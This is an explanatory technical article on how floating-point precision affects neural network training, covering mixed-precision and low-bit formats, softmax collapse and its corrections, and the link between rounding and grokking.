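# How floating-point precision affects neural network training and the measurement of AI models

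## How number formats and rounding work in neural network training

Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation. Each format uses a fixed number of bits per number, so it can represent only certain values, and the hardware rounds every result to one of them. *Precision* is how finely a format separates nearby values. *Range* is how large, or how close to zero, a value can get before the format can no longer represent it. Deep learning long relied on 32-bit numbers. Developers have since moved much of the arithmetic to 16 bits, then 8, and in some large training runs 4, because shorter numbers take less memory and chips multiply them faster. Training usually still works despite the extra rounding error.

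An early exception is Multibox SSD, a network that locates and labels objects in photographs. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) reports that the network scored 76.9% on the standard test when trained with 32-bit numbers, but that training with 16-bit numbers diverged and produced no usable detector. Training changes a network's weights, the numbers it learns, to lower the loss, a single score for how wrong the network's outputs are. The program finds the direction of each change from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a weight or an intermediate value changed slightly. In the 16-bit run, many gradients were too close to zero for the format to represent, so they became zero.

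The solution was to multiply the loss by 8 before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by 8 before updating the weights. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, but in 16-bit arithmetic it preserved gradients that had been up to eight times too small to represent, and the detector reached 77.1%. Narang and colleagues inferred that the detector needed the gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ but not the smaller ones.

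### Sign, exponent and fraction

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits gives a power of two, and the fraction bits give the digits after the binary point:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^exponent

The number 6.5, for instance, is 1.625 × 2², or 1.101 × 2² with the digits in binary. The leading 1 takes up no storage because every ordinary number has it. Exponent bits set the range and fraction bits set the precision. (Many papers say "mantissa bits" for fraction bits, hence the M in names such as E4M3, a format with four exponent bits and three fraction bits.)

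| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |
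| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |

The figures in the last column apply only near 1. A format has the same number of values between any two neighbouring powers of two, so the spacing doubles at each higher power of two. BF16 has 128 steps between 1 and 2, each 0.0078 wide. It also has 128 steps between 256 and 512, each 2 wide, so it cannot represent 257.

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between the exponent and the fraction. FP16 has eight times finer spacing between values than BF16. BF16, which Google introduced, has the same number of exponent bits as FP32 and therefore the same range.

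FP4 has only eight non-negative values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. On its own it could hardly represent a network's weights, most of which are far below 0.5. Short formats therefore use *block scaling*, in which a group of neighbouring values shares one multiplier. In MXFP8, as *KOSMOS* (2026) describes it, each block of 32 consecutive FP8 values shares a single power of two. If an FP4 block with a shared scale of 2⁻⁸ contains 0.02, 0.005 and 0.0008, the stored values come back as 0.0234, 0.0059 and 0. The largest value in a block sets the scale, so smaller values lose precision. Designers keep blocks small to limit this loss, because with one scale for a whole matrix, a few outliers would reduce the precision of all the other values.

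### Rounding, and what it does to a sum

The usual rule is *round to nearest, ties to even*. The hardware takes the representable number closest to the exact result, and if the result lies exactly halfway between two, it takes the one whose last fraction bit is 0. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) describes BF16 addition as aligning the two exponents, adding, shifting the sum back into standard form and rounding it to seven fraction bits. The rounding error is at most half the gap between neighboring representable numbers, which is up to about 0.4% of the result for BF16 and 0.000006% for FP32. On random data, the errors fall in both directions about equally and largely cancel over many operations. Qiu and Yao point out that data with a particular distribution can instead produce errors that fall mostly in one direction and accumulate.

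Rounding does its real damage in a handful of situations.

*Overflow* happens when a result exceeds the largest finite value the format can represent. In FP16, 300 × 300 gives infinity. Further arithmetic on infinities soon yields NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

*Underflow* happens at the other end of the range, when a result is so close to zero that it rounds to zero. FP16 keeps its full precision down to about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. Below that, its values are evenly spaced and have fewer and fewer significant bits, down to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The SSD detector's lost gradients were too small for this range. BF16 keeps its full precision down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸.

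*Absorption* occurs when a + b rounds to a because b is less than half the spacing between representable numbers at a, or is exactly half and the tie rounds to a. It depends on the relative size of the two numbers, so neither has to be extreme. A BF16 counter that goes up by 1 at a time gets stuck at 256, because 257 lies halfway between the representable values 256 and 258 and the tie rounds to 256.

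*Cancellation* occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The digits they share cancel out, so any earlier rounding error becomes a larger fraction of the result. For example, BF16 stores 1.01 as 1.0078, and subtracting 1 gives 0.0078 instead of 0.01. The subtraction is exact, but the relative error has grown from 0.2% to 22%.

Absorption also means that the order of addition matters. In BF16, for example, 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 can give 1 or 1.0078, but not the exact sum, 1.006, which the format cannot represent. When the numbers are added from left to right, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1 because it is closer to 1 than to the next value, 1.0078. The second addition rounds to 1 for the same reason. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, which is more than half the spacing at 1, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

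Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of a sum can change its result, and large programs rarely control that order completely. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most networks, splits a long sum among many small processors. If each one adds its partial total to a shared memory location as it finishes, the order can differ from run to run, and so can the last bits of the result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large language models from China, traces non-determinism in training to this kind of accumulation. The engineers removed it by giving each processor its own buffer and then adding the buffers in a fixed order. The way a program splits a sum may also depend on how many inputs it processes at once, so the result for one input can change with the size of the batch. A program without this effect has batch invariance.

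### From scores to weight updates

A classifier or language model ends in a list of *logits*, one raw score for each class or each token (a word or piece of a word). The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y

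Its gradient is simple. The derivative of the log-sum term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, and the last term contributes −1 for the correct class only. Hence

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

where the target tᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41 and the gradients are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. A step against the gradient raises the first logit and lowers the other two, and the push weakens as the model grows more confident.

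The exponential of a logit of 12 would overflow FP16, so programs first subtract the largest logit from all of them. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1. It does not prevent absorption. If the correct class's logit is far enough above the others, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the loss and that class's gradient become exactly 0. This failure is known as softmax collapse.

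Gradients reach the weights through an optimiser, and the most common one for large models is Adam, usually in the variant AdamW. For each weight θ, Adam keeps two moving averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both start at zero and would be too small in the first steps, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to get corrected values m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ. The update is

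θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η [ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λ θₜ₋₁ ]

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and ε is a small constant, commonly 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six fully open language models, gives typical values: β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and for the largest model a peak learning rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.073. At that peak rate, weight decay removes about one part in 100,000 of each weight per step.

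Because Adam divides by √v̂, its step size barely depends on the overall size of the gradients. If all of them shrink a thousandfold, so do m̂ and √v̂, and the step stays the same until √v̂ gets close to ε. Tiny gradients can therefore still move weights by a normal amount, unless they have underflowed to zero, which division cannot reverse. Adam's own quantities can also underflow. A gradient of 10⁻⁴ is representable in FP16, but its square, 10⁻⁸, rounds to zero, and so does the usual ε.

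### One step of mixed-precision training

Narang and colleagues found a way to do most of the arithmetic in FP16 and still match the accuracy of FP32. Their recipe, *mixed-precision training*, keeps a few sensitive quantities in the longer format. One training step goes like this:

1. The program keeps *master weights* in FP32 and makes an FP16 copy of them.
2. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of training examples with the FP16 copy. The chip multiplies pairs of FP16 numbers but adds the products in FP32, and rounds the total to FP16 only on writing it to memory. Long sums inside softmax and normalisation layers also run in FP32.
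3. The program multiplies the loss by a scaling factor S.
4. The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers by the chain rule. Every gradient comes out S times larger, which lifts the small ones above FP16's lower limit.
5. The program divides the weight gradients by S and checks them for infinities and NaNs. If it finds any, it can skip the update and move on to the next batch.
6. The optimiser updates the FP32 master weights, where small changes survive that a 16-bit weight would absorb.

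Step 2 guards against absorption inside a matrix multiplication, where thousands of small products may be added to one growing total. Steps 3 to 5 are *loss scaling*, the general form of the factor of 8 that made training work for the SSD detector. If S is a power of two, the multiplication only changes exponents and adds no rounding error. The gradients are divided by S before any other processing, so settings such as the limit on gradient size don't need to change.

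The scaling factor S must be large enough to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, but small enough to keep large ones from overflowing. If S pushes the largest gradient past 65,504, it overflows to infinity, and a single update containing infinities permanently ruins the weights. Narang and colleagues used constant values of S from 8 to about 32,000, and many of their networks needed no scaling. Later software adjusts S during training, raising it after a run of steps without overflow and lowering it as soon as an overflow occurs (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*).

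The recipe was tested on a broad range of models for its time. Six image classifiers trained in mixed precision came within 0.3 percentage points of their FP32 accuracy with all other settings unchanged. ResNet-50, a standard benchmark network, scored 76.04% in mixed precision and 75.92% in FP32. Two speech recognisers made 5 to 10% fewer errors with 16-bit storage, and the researchers suggested that the coarser numbers might reduce overfitting. However, three FP32 runs of a translation model in the same paper ended at noticeably different accuracy despite identical settings, so a modest gain may not be due to the format.

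The master weights and the FP16 copy together take 50% more memory than FP32 weights alone. Total memory still falls by roughly half, because the intermediate values that the program saves for the backward pass take far more memory than the weights, and each now uses half as many bits.

### From FP16 to BF16, FP8 and FP4

Loss scaling works, but it is a nuisance in a run that spans thousands of chips, because before each update they all have to synchronize on whether any overflow has occurred and which factor to use next. BF16 avoids this problem because it has the range of FP32, so gradients that would vanish in FP16 stay representable. Developers could switch to it with little other change. Google's chips supported it first, and NVIDIA's followed with the Ampere generation. Qi and colleagues say BF16 became the standard for large language models because of this convenience and stability.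 It has three fewer fraction bits than FP16, but pretraining (the first and longest phase, in which a language model learns to predict text) could mostly do without them.

Such changes have taken years to spread. *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, found that FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models by about their third year and became the default within five. The group expected FP8 to be standard by around 2028. However, it could identify the training format of only 272 of 837 notable models, and developers of many recent high-profile models disclose too little to tell. Outsiders therefore learn about current practice mainly from developers who publish their training recipes.

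In 2026, those recipes use all three lengths. NVIDIA's guide to its training software, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), treats BF16 as standard practice and FP8 and FP4 as more aggressive choices. The largest *K2-Horizon* model, with 375 billion parameters, follows the 2017 recipe but replaces FP16 with BF16. It runs the forward and backward passes in BF16, and uses FP32 to store the master weights and sum gradients across chips.

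Other developers train in FP8. The model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) trained in FP8 for about 70 days on 512 GPUs, with weights and gradients in FP32 and Adam's two averages in BF16. DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, also uses an FP8 framework with FP32 master weights, and switches part of the network to FP4 after pretraining to make the finished model cheaper to run. Some FP8 recipes use the E4M3 variant in the forward pass and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. The drop in quality can be very small. *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget project that compared matched runs at five model sizes, found that FP8 raised the loss on held-out text by less than 0.004 relative to BF16, and that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained 1.36 times as fast with FP8.

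FP4 is now used in full-scale pretraining as well. NVIDIA trained the 550-billion-parameter model of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, its own block-scaled 4-bit format. To estimate how much NVFP4 raised the loss, the developers branched off from the run at three points, continued each branch in BF16 and compared the losses, which differed by less than 0.4% on average. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a smaller model in the same family from NVFP4 to 8-bit numbers late in training improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on downstream tests, so the developers stayed with 4 bits to the end.

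A model "trained in FP4" uses FP4 for the inputs of most large matrix multiplications and for little else. In the NVFP4 phase of *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), the model's weights stayed in BF16, while the master weights, Adam's averages and the gradient sums stayed in FP32. The 4-bit multiplications made training about 20% faster than in BF16. Nemotron 3 Ultra also kept the final 15% of its layers, its attention projections and several other parts out of FP4.

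Those exemptions appear to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4, and it diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The same recipe ran stably to a trillion tokens with the last 15% of the network in BF16. Short trials would not have revealed this divergence, and they were also unreliable for judging milder differences between recipes. In the team's comparisons on a 30-billion-parameter model, the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at the start.

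## How the softmax loss loses its gradient in confident models

PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, computes the loss in FP32 even when its mixed-precision mode runs most of the network in 16 bits. Softmax collapse, which Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues named in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), can still occur in FP32. For example, a confident model whose true loss is 3 × 10⁻⁸ can have a computed loss of exactly 0.

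### From a large margin to a zero gradient

Collapse depends on the logit margin m, which is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others:

m = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(zⱼ)

In a confident and correct prediction, z_y is the largest logit, the one that the program subtracts from all the others. The correct class therefore adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, and the wrong classes together add e^(−m). The probability of the correct class and the loss are then

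p_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

L = log(1 + e^(−m))

and the gradients are

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1 = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

∂L/∂zⱼ = exp(zⱼ − z_y) / (1 + e^(−m)) for each wrong class j

In exact arithmetic the gradients sum to zero, because the upward push on the correct logit equals the total downward push on the others.

Once the margin m is large enough, adding e^(−m) to 1 in floating-point arithmetic gives exactly 1. The denominator is then 1, so the loss is log 1 = 0 and the correct class's gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. The wrong classes keep their gradients because the program computes each numerator exp(zⱼ − z_y) without adding it to a much larger number. The gradients across all classes, which should sum to zero, now sum to about e^(−m). Training therefore keeps lowering the wrong logits but stops raising the correct one.

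*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. Relative to the correct class's 1, each wrong class adds e^(−18), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, to the softmax denominator. Their total is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, and the margin is 17.3. FP32 values just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, and the total is less than half of that, so the denominator rounds to 1. The computed gradients are 0, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but the first should be −3.0 × 10⁻⁸. FP32 can store that value, but the program loses it by adding 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 before subtracting 1.

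The missing gradient can stop a model from generalising, and it can mislead robustness tests that follow gradients to find a model's weak points. The unbalanced remainder can cause loss spikes. Barron and colleagues note that the softmax function has the same fault wherever a network uses it, because its backward pass also treats the largest probability as exactly 1.

### The threshold in each format

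With f fraction bits, the spacing just above 1 is 2^(−f), and rounding to nearest discards anything added to 1 that is at most half that spacing. Collapse begins when e^(−m) falls to 2^(−f−1), at a margin m of (f + 1) × ln 2. Maaz (2026) derives the thresholds for BF16, FP32 and FP64 this way in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, and they match the margins at which Barron and colleagues saw the gradient vanish. The same formula gives the FP16 value below. The last column follows from the smallest positive number in each format, which Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) list in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*.

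| Format | Half the spacing above 1 | Precision threshold (margin) | Gap at which a wrong class's exponential underflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0039 | 5.5 | about 92 |
| FP16 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.00049 | 7.6 | about 17 |
| FP32 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.6 | about 103 |
| FP64 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 | about 744 |

A loss computed in BF16 rounds to zero once the model assigns the right answer a probability of 99.6%. In FP32, this happens only when the combined probability of all the wrong answers falls below about 1 in 17 million.

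Some papers put the FP32 threshold at about 16. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, give it as 23 ln 2, or 15.9, and Prieto and colleagues write that adding any number below 2⁻²³ to 1 gives 1. Both use the full gap between 1 and the next FP32 number, which would be right if the hardware cut off the extra bits. Under round-to-nearest, adding a number between 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²³ to 1 rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. At a margin of 16.2, for instance, e^(−m) is 9.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the denominator becomes 1 + 2⁻²³ and the loss is somewhat too large rather than zero.

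Liu and colleagues also measure the gap to the highest-scoring wrong class rather than the margin against all the wrong classes together. With 96 equally unlikely wrong classes, the gap is larger than the margin by ln 96, or about 4.6. The thresholds in the table also depend on the order of addition. They assume that the program sums the small exponentials before adding them to the 1. If it adds them one at a time to a total that already contains the 1, each can be absorbed separately at a lower margin.

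### Absorption and underflow

A wrong class's exponential can also become too small for the format to represent, so it rounds to zero and that class's gradient becomes zero as well. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) call this second kind of collapse underflow softmax collapse in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*. If it happens to every wrong class, the example contributes no gradient. In FP32, underflow requires a logit gap of about 103, or about 87 on hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero. Absorption happens at a much smaller gap, except in FP16, whose narrow range puts the two thresholds only about 9 apart.

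Van den Beemt and colleagues point out that using higher precision for the loss and its gradient with respect to the logits is enough to fix absorption. Fixing underflow also requires higher precision in the rest of the backward pass, since gradients that small would otherwise vanish again as they pass through the layers. Liu and colleagues separated the two experimentally while looking for the cause of periodic loss spikes. They kept every logit within 100 of the largest, which rules out underflow in FP32, and the spikes continued.

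Absorption also occurs in fairly ordinary training. Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model on web text, mostly in BF16 but with the loss in FP32. Of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step, about 4,000 had a loss of exactly zero. These tokens were almost fully predictable from context, such as "org" in "example.org" or "last" in a form that asks for first and last names. The missing gradient for each is less than 6 × 10⁻⁸, negligible next to the gradients of the tokens that the model still gets wrong. The proportion can be much higher in a model that has fitted all its training data. In an image classifier they trained without weight decay, about half of the samples had collapsed after a million steps.

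### Why the margin keeps growing

Cross-entropy never reaches zero at a finite margin m, because log(1 + e^(−m)) is positive for every finite m. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss. The predictions don't change, because the logits stay in the same order. Prieto and colleagues call lowering the loss this way *naive loss minimisation*.

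Training can enlarge the logits of many networks simply by enlarging the weights. If a network has L layers, no bias terms and the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, then multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies every logit by c^L. Take a three-layer network in which the correct logit is 14 above each of two wrong ones, a margin of 13.3. Making every weight 10% larger multiplies the gap by 1.33, to 18.6. The margin is then 17.9, past the FP32 threshold, and the network still gives the same answers. In networks with bias terms or skip connections, scaling every weight generally doesn't multiply all the logits by the same factor, but scaling the last layer alone usually has the same effect.

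Prieto and colleagues tested whether training moves in this direction. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113, a standard task for studying delayed generalisation, and compared each update with the current weights. Once the networks had fitted the training data, the updates quickly aligned with the weights. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached 0.9 in the output layers. Adding bias terms made little difference. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits.

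The optimiser affects how fast this happens. Under plain gradient descent, the steps shrink along with the gradient, so the margin grows more and more slowly, while Adam's steps stay nearly the same length. Van den Beemt and colleagues still found softmax collapse when they ran plain gradient descent for 20 million steps on a small set of handwritten digits. Mean squared error does not keep pushing the logits to grow, because it penalises their distance from a fixed target, including when they overshoot it.

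Weight decay can stop the growth, and Barron and colleagues worked out where. When AdamW's parameters stop moving, the gradient term and the decay term cancel for every weight θ:

g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

As long as the gradient g is much larger than ε, the first term has a size of about 1 and the margin m keeps rising. Once g falls below ε, the term shrinks in proportion to g, until weight decay can balance it. After the model has fitted the training data, g shrinks as e^(−m), so the margin should level off near ln(1/ε). For the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, that is 18.4, slightly above the FP32 threshold of 16.6. An ε of 10⁻⁷ would lower it to 16.1 and avoid the collapse.

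The predicted margins closely matched those measured in the experiments, which trained a small transformer with a corrected loss and a strong weight decay of λ = 1. With ε at 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, the predicted margins were 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the measured ones were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. Without weight decay, the margins rose past these values.

### Higher precision and replacement losses

The simplest repair is to compute the loss in FP64, which requires converting only the logits and raises the threshold from 16.6 to 36.7. Van den Beemt and colleagues call this a "band-aid solution", since the logits keep growing. In their million-step run on handwritten digits, FP64 prevented most of the collapse, but the number of absorbed sums was still rising steadily. It helped less with an 18-layer image classifier that had skip connections and no normalisation layers, whose logits quickly grew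 past the limits of both FP32 and FP64, within a million updates. Barron and colleagues lowered ε to 10⁻¹⁶, which should have made the margin settle at 36.8, just beyond the FP64 threshold, but with the standard loss it ended at 30.1 on average.

Prieto and colleagues changed the function instead. Their *StableMax* replaces the exponential in softmax with one that grows only linearly:

StableMax(xᵢ) = s(xᵢ) / Σⱼ s(xⱼ)

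s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

StableMax turns the logits 9, −9 and −9 into 10, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.99999997 under softmax. Absorption would need far larger logits. StableMax worked as intended on small arithmetic tasks, but it is a different loss, and it reduced accuracy on harder tasks. An image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 69.3% to 65.9%. The share of cases in which a small language model had the right token among its top five guesses fell from 60.5% to 51.9%. StableMax also does not stop the logits from growing, and Barron and colleagues measured margins in the thousands.

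According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the creators of two compact reasoning models, HRM and TRM, nevertheless chose StableMax for its stability. The paper tries to recover some of softmax's accuracy with two variants that replace s(x) with the first terms of the exponential's power series, up to the third or fifth power.

Prieto and colleagues also tested two better-known adjustments. Dividing the logits by a large constant, or temperature, only delayed the collapse. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, so that the best margin is finite. It prevented collapse, but the model never generalised fully. They also targeted the growth itself with an optimiser called ⊥Grad, which removes the component of each gradient that points along the weights. Its results were closer than StableMax's to those of the ordinary loss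 on both harder tasks, at 69.0% on ImageNet and 59.6% on the language task.

Liu and colleagues kept the loss unchanged and made the logit gradients sum to zero again by subtracting their average from each one. In the three-class example, this changes the gradients from 0, 1.5 and 1.5 to −1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 (all times 10⁻⁸). The correct class still gets only a third of its true gradient, and with 31 classes it would get only one thirty-first.

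### An exact rewriting

None of this is necessary if the program never adds e^(−m) to 1 in the first place. Barron and colleagues rewrote the cross-entropy to avoid it:

1. Subtract the correct class's logit from each of the others.
2. Add up the exponentials of these differences, leaving out the correct class. The sum is s = e^(−m).
3. Compute the loss as log1p(s), a standard library function that returns log(1 + s) accurately even when s is tiny.

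The gradients are then accurate without further changes. The gradient for each wrong class is exp(zⱼ − z_y) / (1 + s). The correct logit enters the loss only through the differences in step 1, so its gradient is minus the sum of the others, or −s / (1 + s). The denominator may still round to 1, but the gradient stays accurate because s is also in the numerator. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the loss is correctly computed as 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ and the first gradient as −3.0 × 10⁻⁸. If a wrong class has the largest logit, the code also subtracts the largest difference to prevent overflow. The results stay accurate until the exponentials underflow, at a margin of about 88 in FP32.

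The rewritten loss works in low-precision formats without converting any values to higher precision. In the small transformer, with ε set to 10⁻⁸, the final margin under the standard loss was 5.1 in BF16, 13.0 in FP32 and 17.9 in FP64. Under the rewritten loss, it was 17.9 in all three formats.

Numerical analysts had published most of the relevant analysis years earlier. Blanchard and colleagues recommended leaving the largest term out of the sum s and using log1p, because 1 + s rounds to 1 when s is small. For softmax, they judged it safe to form 1 + s, since a small s hardly affects the result. That is true of the probabilities, but training subtracts 1 from the largest one, which leaves only the small part that was lost when 1 + s rounded to 1.

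### A gradient between identical models

Barron and colleagues found a second fault, *softmax cancellation*, which affects distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. The gradient is still pᵢ − tᵢ, but tᵢ is now the teacher's probability for class i. Standard code computes the two sets of probabilities separately, then subtracts them. When the student and teacher nearly agree, most of the digits cancel and the rounding errors remain.

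Suppose the teacher's logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the student's are the same except that the first two are off by about 10⁻⁷ in opposite directions. The standard FP32 gradient for the second class is almost three times too small, and the gradient for the third has the wrong sign. Even a student with exactly the teacher's logits can get a nonzero gradient, because the program calculates the teacher's probabilities with softmax and the student's by exponentiating a log-softmax. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

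The remedy is to start from the differences between the logits, δᵢ = student logit − teacher logit:

pᵢ − tᵢ = tᵢ × (exp(sᵢ) − 1), where sᵢ = δᵢ − log Σⱼ tⱼ exp(δⱼ)

The code evaluates exp(sᵢ) − 1 with expm1, the counterpart of log1p, and handles the logarithm in a similar way. The gradient is zero if all the differences are zero.

To test how much this matters in training, the researchers gave a small student network the exact weights of a teacher that had learned addition modulo 53 perfectly, then trained the student for 2,000 steps with Adam. The student had nothing to learn, so its weights should not have changed. With the standard loss in BF16, the false gradients were around 10⁻³, and the student drifted away from the teacher and lost test accuracy. In FP32 they were around 10⁻⁸, but that is as large as Adam's ε, so the steps were still a sizeable fraction of their normal size. The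 student's probabilities moved away from the teacher's at first and never fully returned. In FP64 the false gradients were around 10⁻¹⁷, too small to change the FP32 weights. With the corrected loss, the student stayed identical to the teacher in every format.

This fault is worst when the student starts as a perfect copy of the teacher. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such small gaps between student and teacher, and the extreme margins in their other experiments, are uncommon in large-scale training. They argue for the corrected functions mainly because switching is easy and causes no meaningful slowdown.

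### Finding such errors with tests

Neither fault produces an infinity or a NaN, so a program that checks only for those will miss both. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-scan classifier that predicted "no tumor" instead of "tumor" because of a numerical bug. The paper's method detects such errors by comparing a function's output with that of a more stable implementation, if one exists.

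Maaz showed that property-based testing can find the softmax faults without a reference implementation. In this method, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool searches for inputs that break it. Maaz wrote two rules of a few lines each. The first is that the gradients of each softmax output must sum to zero, within a tiny tolerance. The second is that the distillation gradient must be zero when student and teacher have the same logits. The Python library Hypothesis tried up to 10,000 random inputs in FP64, and PyTorch's built-in functions failed both tests. The logits 0 and 37, whose difference is just past the threshold of 36.7, broke the first rule, and the logits 0 and 1 broke the second.

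The same tests then exposed an error in the code that Barron and colleagues had published. For logits of 10³⁰⁸ and −10³⁰⁸, the code returned the right probabilities, but every gradient was NaN. Subtracting the largest logit from the other one gave minus infinity because of overflow. The code left the largest term out of the sum of exponentials, so the sum was 0. It then took the logarithm of that sum, and the derivative of the logarithm is not finite at 0.

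No realistic model has logits of 10³⁰⁸, but language models routinely set logits to minus infinity to stop each token from drawing on later ones. This leaves the first token with only itself to draw on, so the published softmax would have produced NaN gradients in any such model. PyTorch's standard version handles this case correctly. Maaz's correction passes the sum directly to log1p, whose derivative at 0 is 1.

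Barron and colleagues have since corrected their paper and credited Maaz. They explain that their results stand because the code that produced them never contained the error. The error seems to have come from an "over-eager agent", an AI system that had simplified the code for publication.

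## Whether rounding decides when a model suddenly generalises

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic tables, and addition modulo 113 has become a standard test case. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder of their sum after division by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. It soon gets every training pair right, while its test accuracy stays near 1%, the level of guessing. Thousands of steps later, test accuracy climbs to almost 100%. (A late gain in robustness to adversarial inputs can look similar, but van den Beemt and colleagues argue that it is a different effect.)

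Networks can learn the rule without weight decay when the training set is large, but they seemed to need it when the set was smaller. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that small transformers did not grok on this task without weight decay or some other regularisation, and took much longer when the decay was weak. *Omnigrok* (2022) also found that networks with less weight decay spent longer overfitting. In one experiment in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a weight decay of only 10⁻⁴ was enough for all five runs to generalise within the training budget, while none of the five runs without it did.

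This was puzzling because, in exact arithmetic, a network that has fitted its data still has a nonzero loss and a gradient to follow. Prieto and colleagues proposed that rounding had removed part of that gradient.

### Runs that stop improving when the loss rounds to zero

Prieto and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and a fully connected network (MLP) with two hidden layers of 200 units. They trained without weight decay and used the whole training set at every step. In the MLP, they tracked how many training examples had reached softmax collapse, where the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. They also varied the training set size and the number format used to compute the softmax.

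On the larger training sets, the MLP began to generalise without weight decay, but its test accuracy stopped rising when collapse set in. Higher precision delayed the collapse, so test accuracy ended highest in FP64, lower in FP32 and lowest in FP16. Smaller training sets are easier to memorise, so the logits grow large sooner and the collapse comes earlier. When the model trained on 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, so the run looked as if it could never grok.

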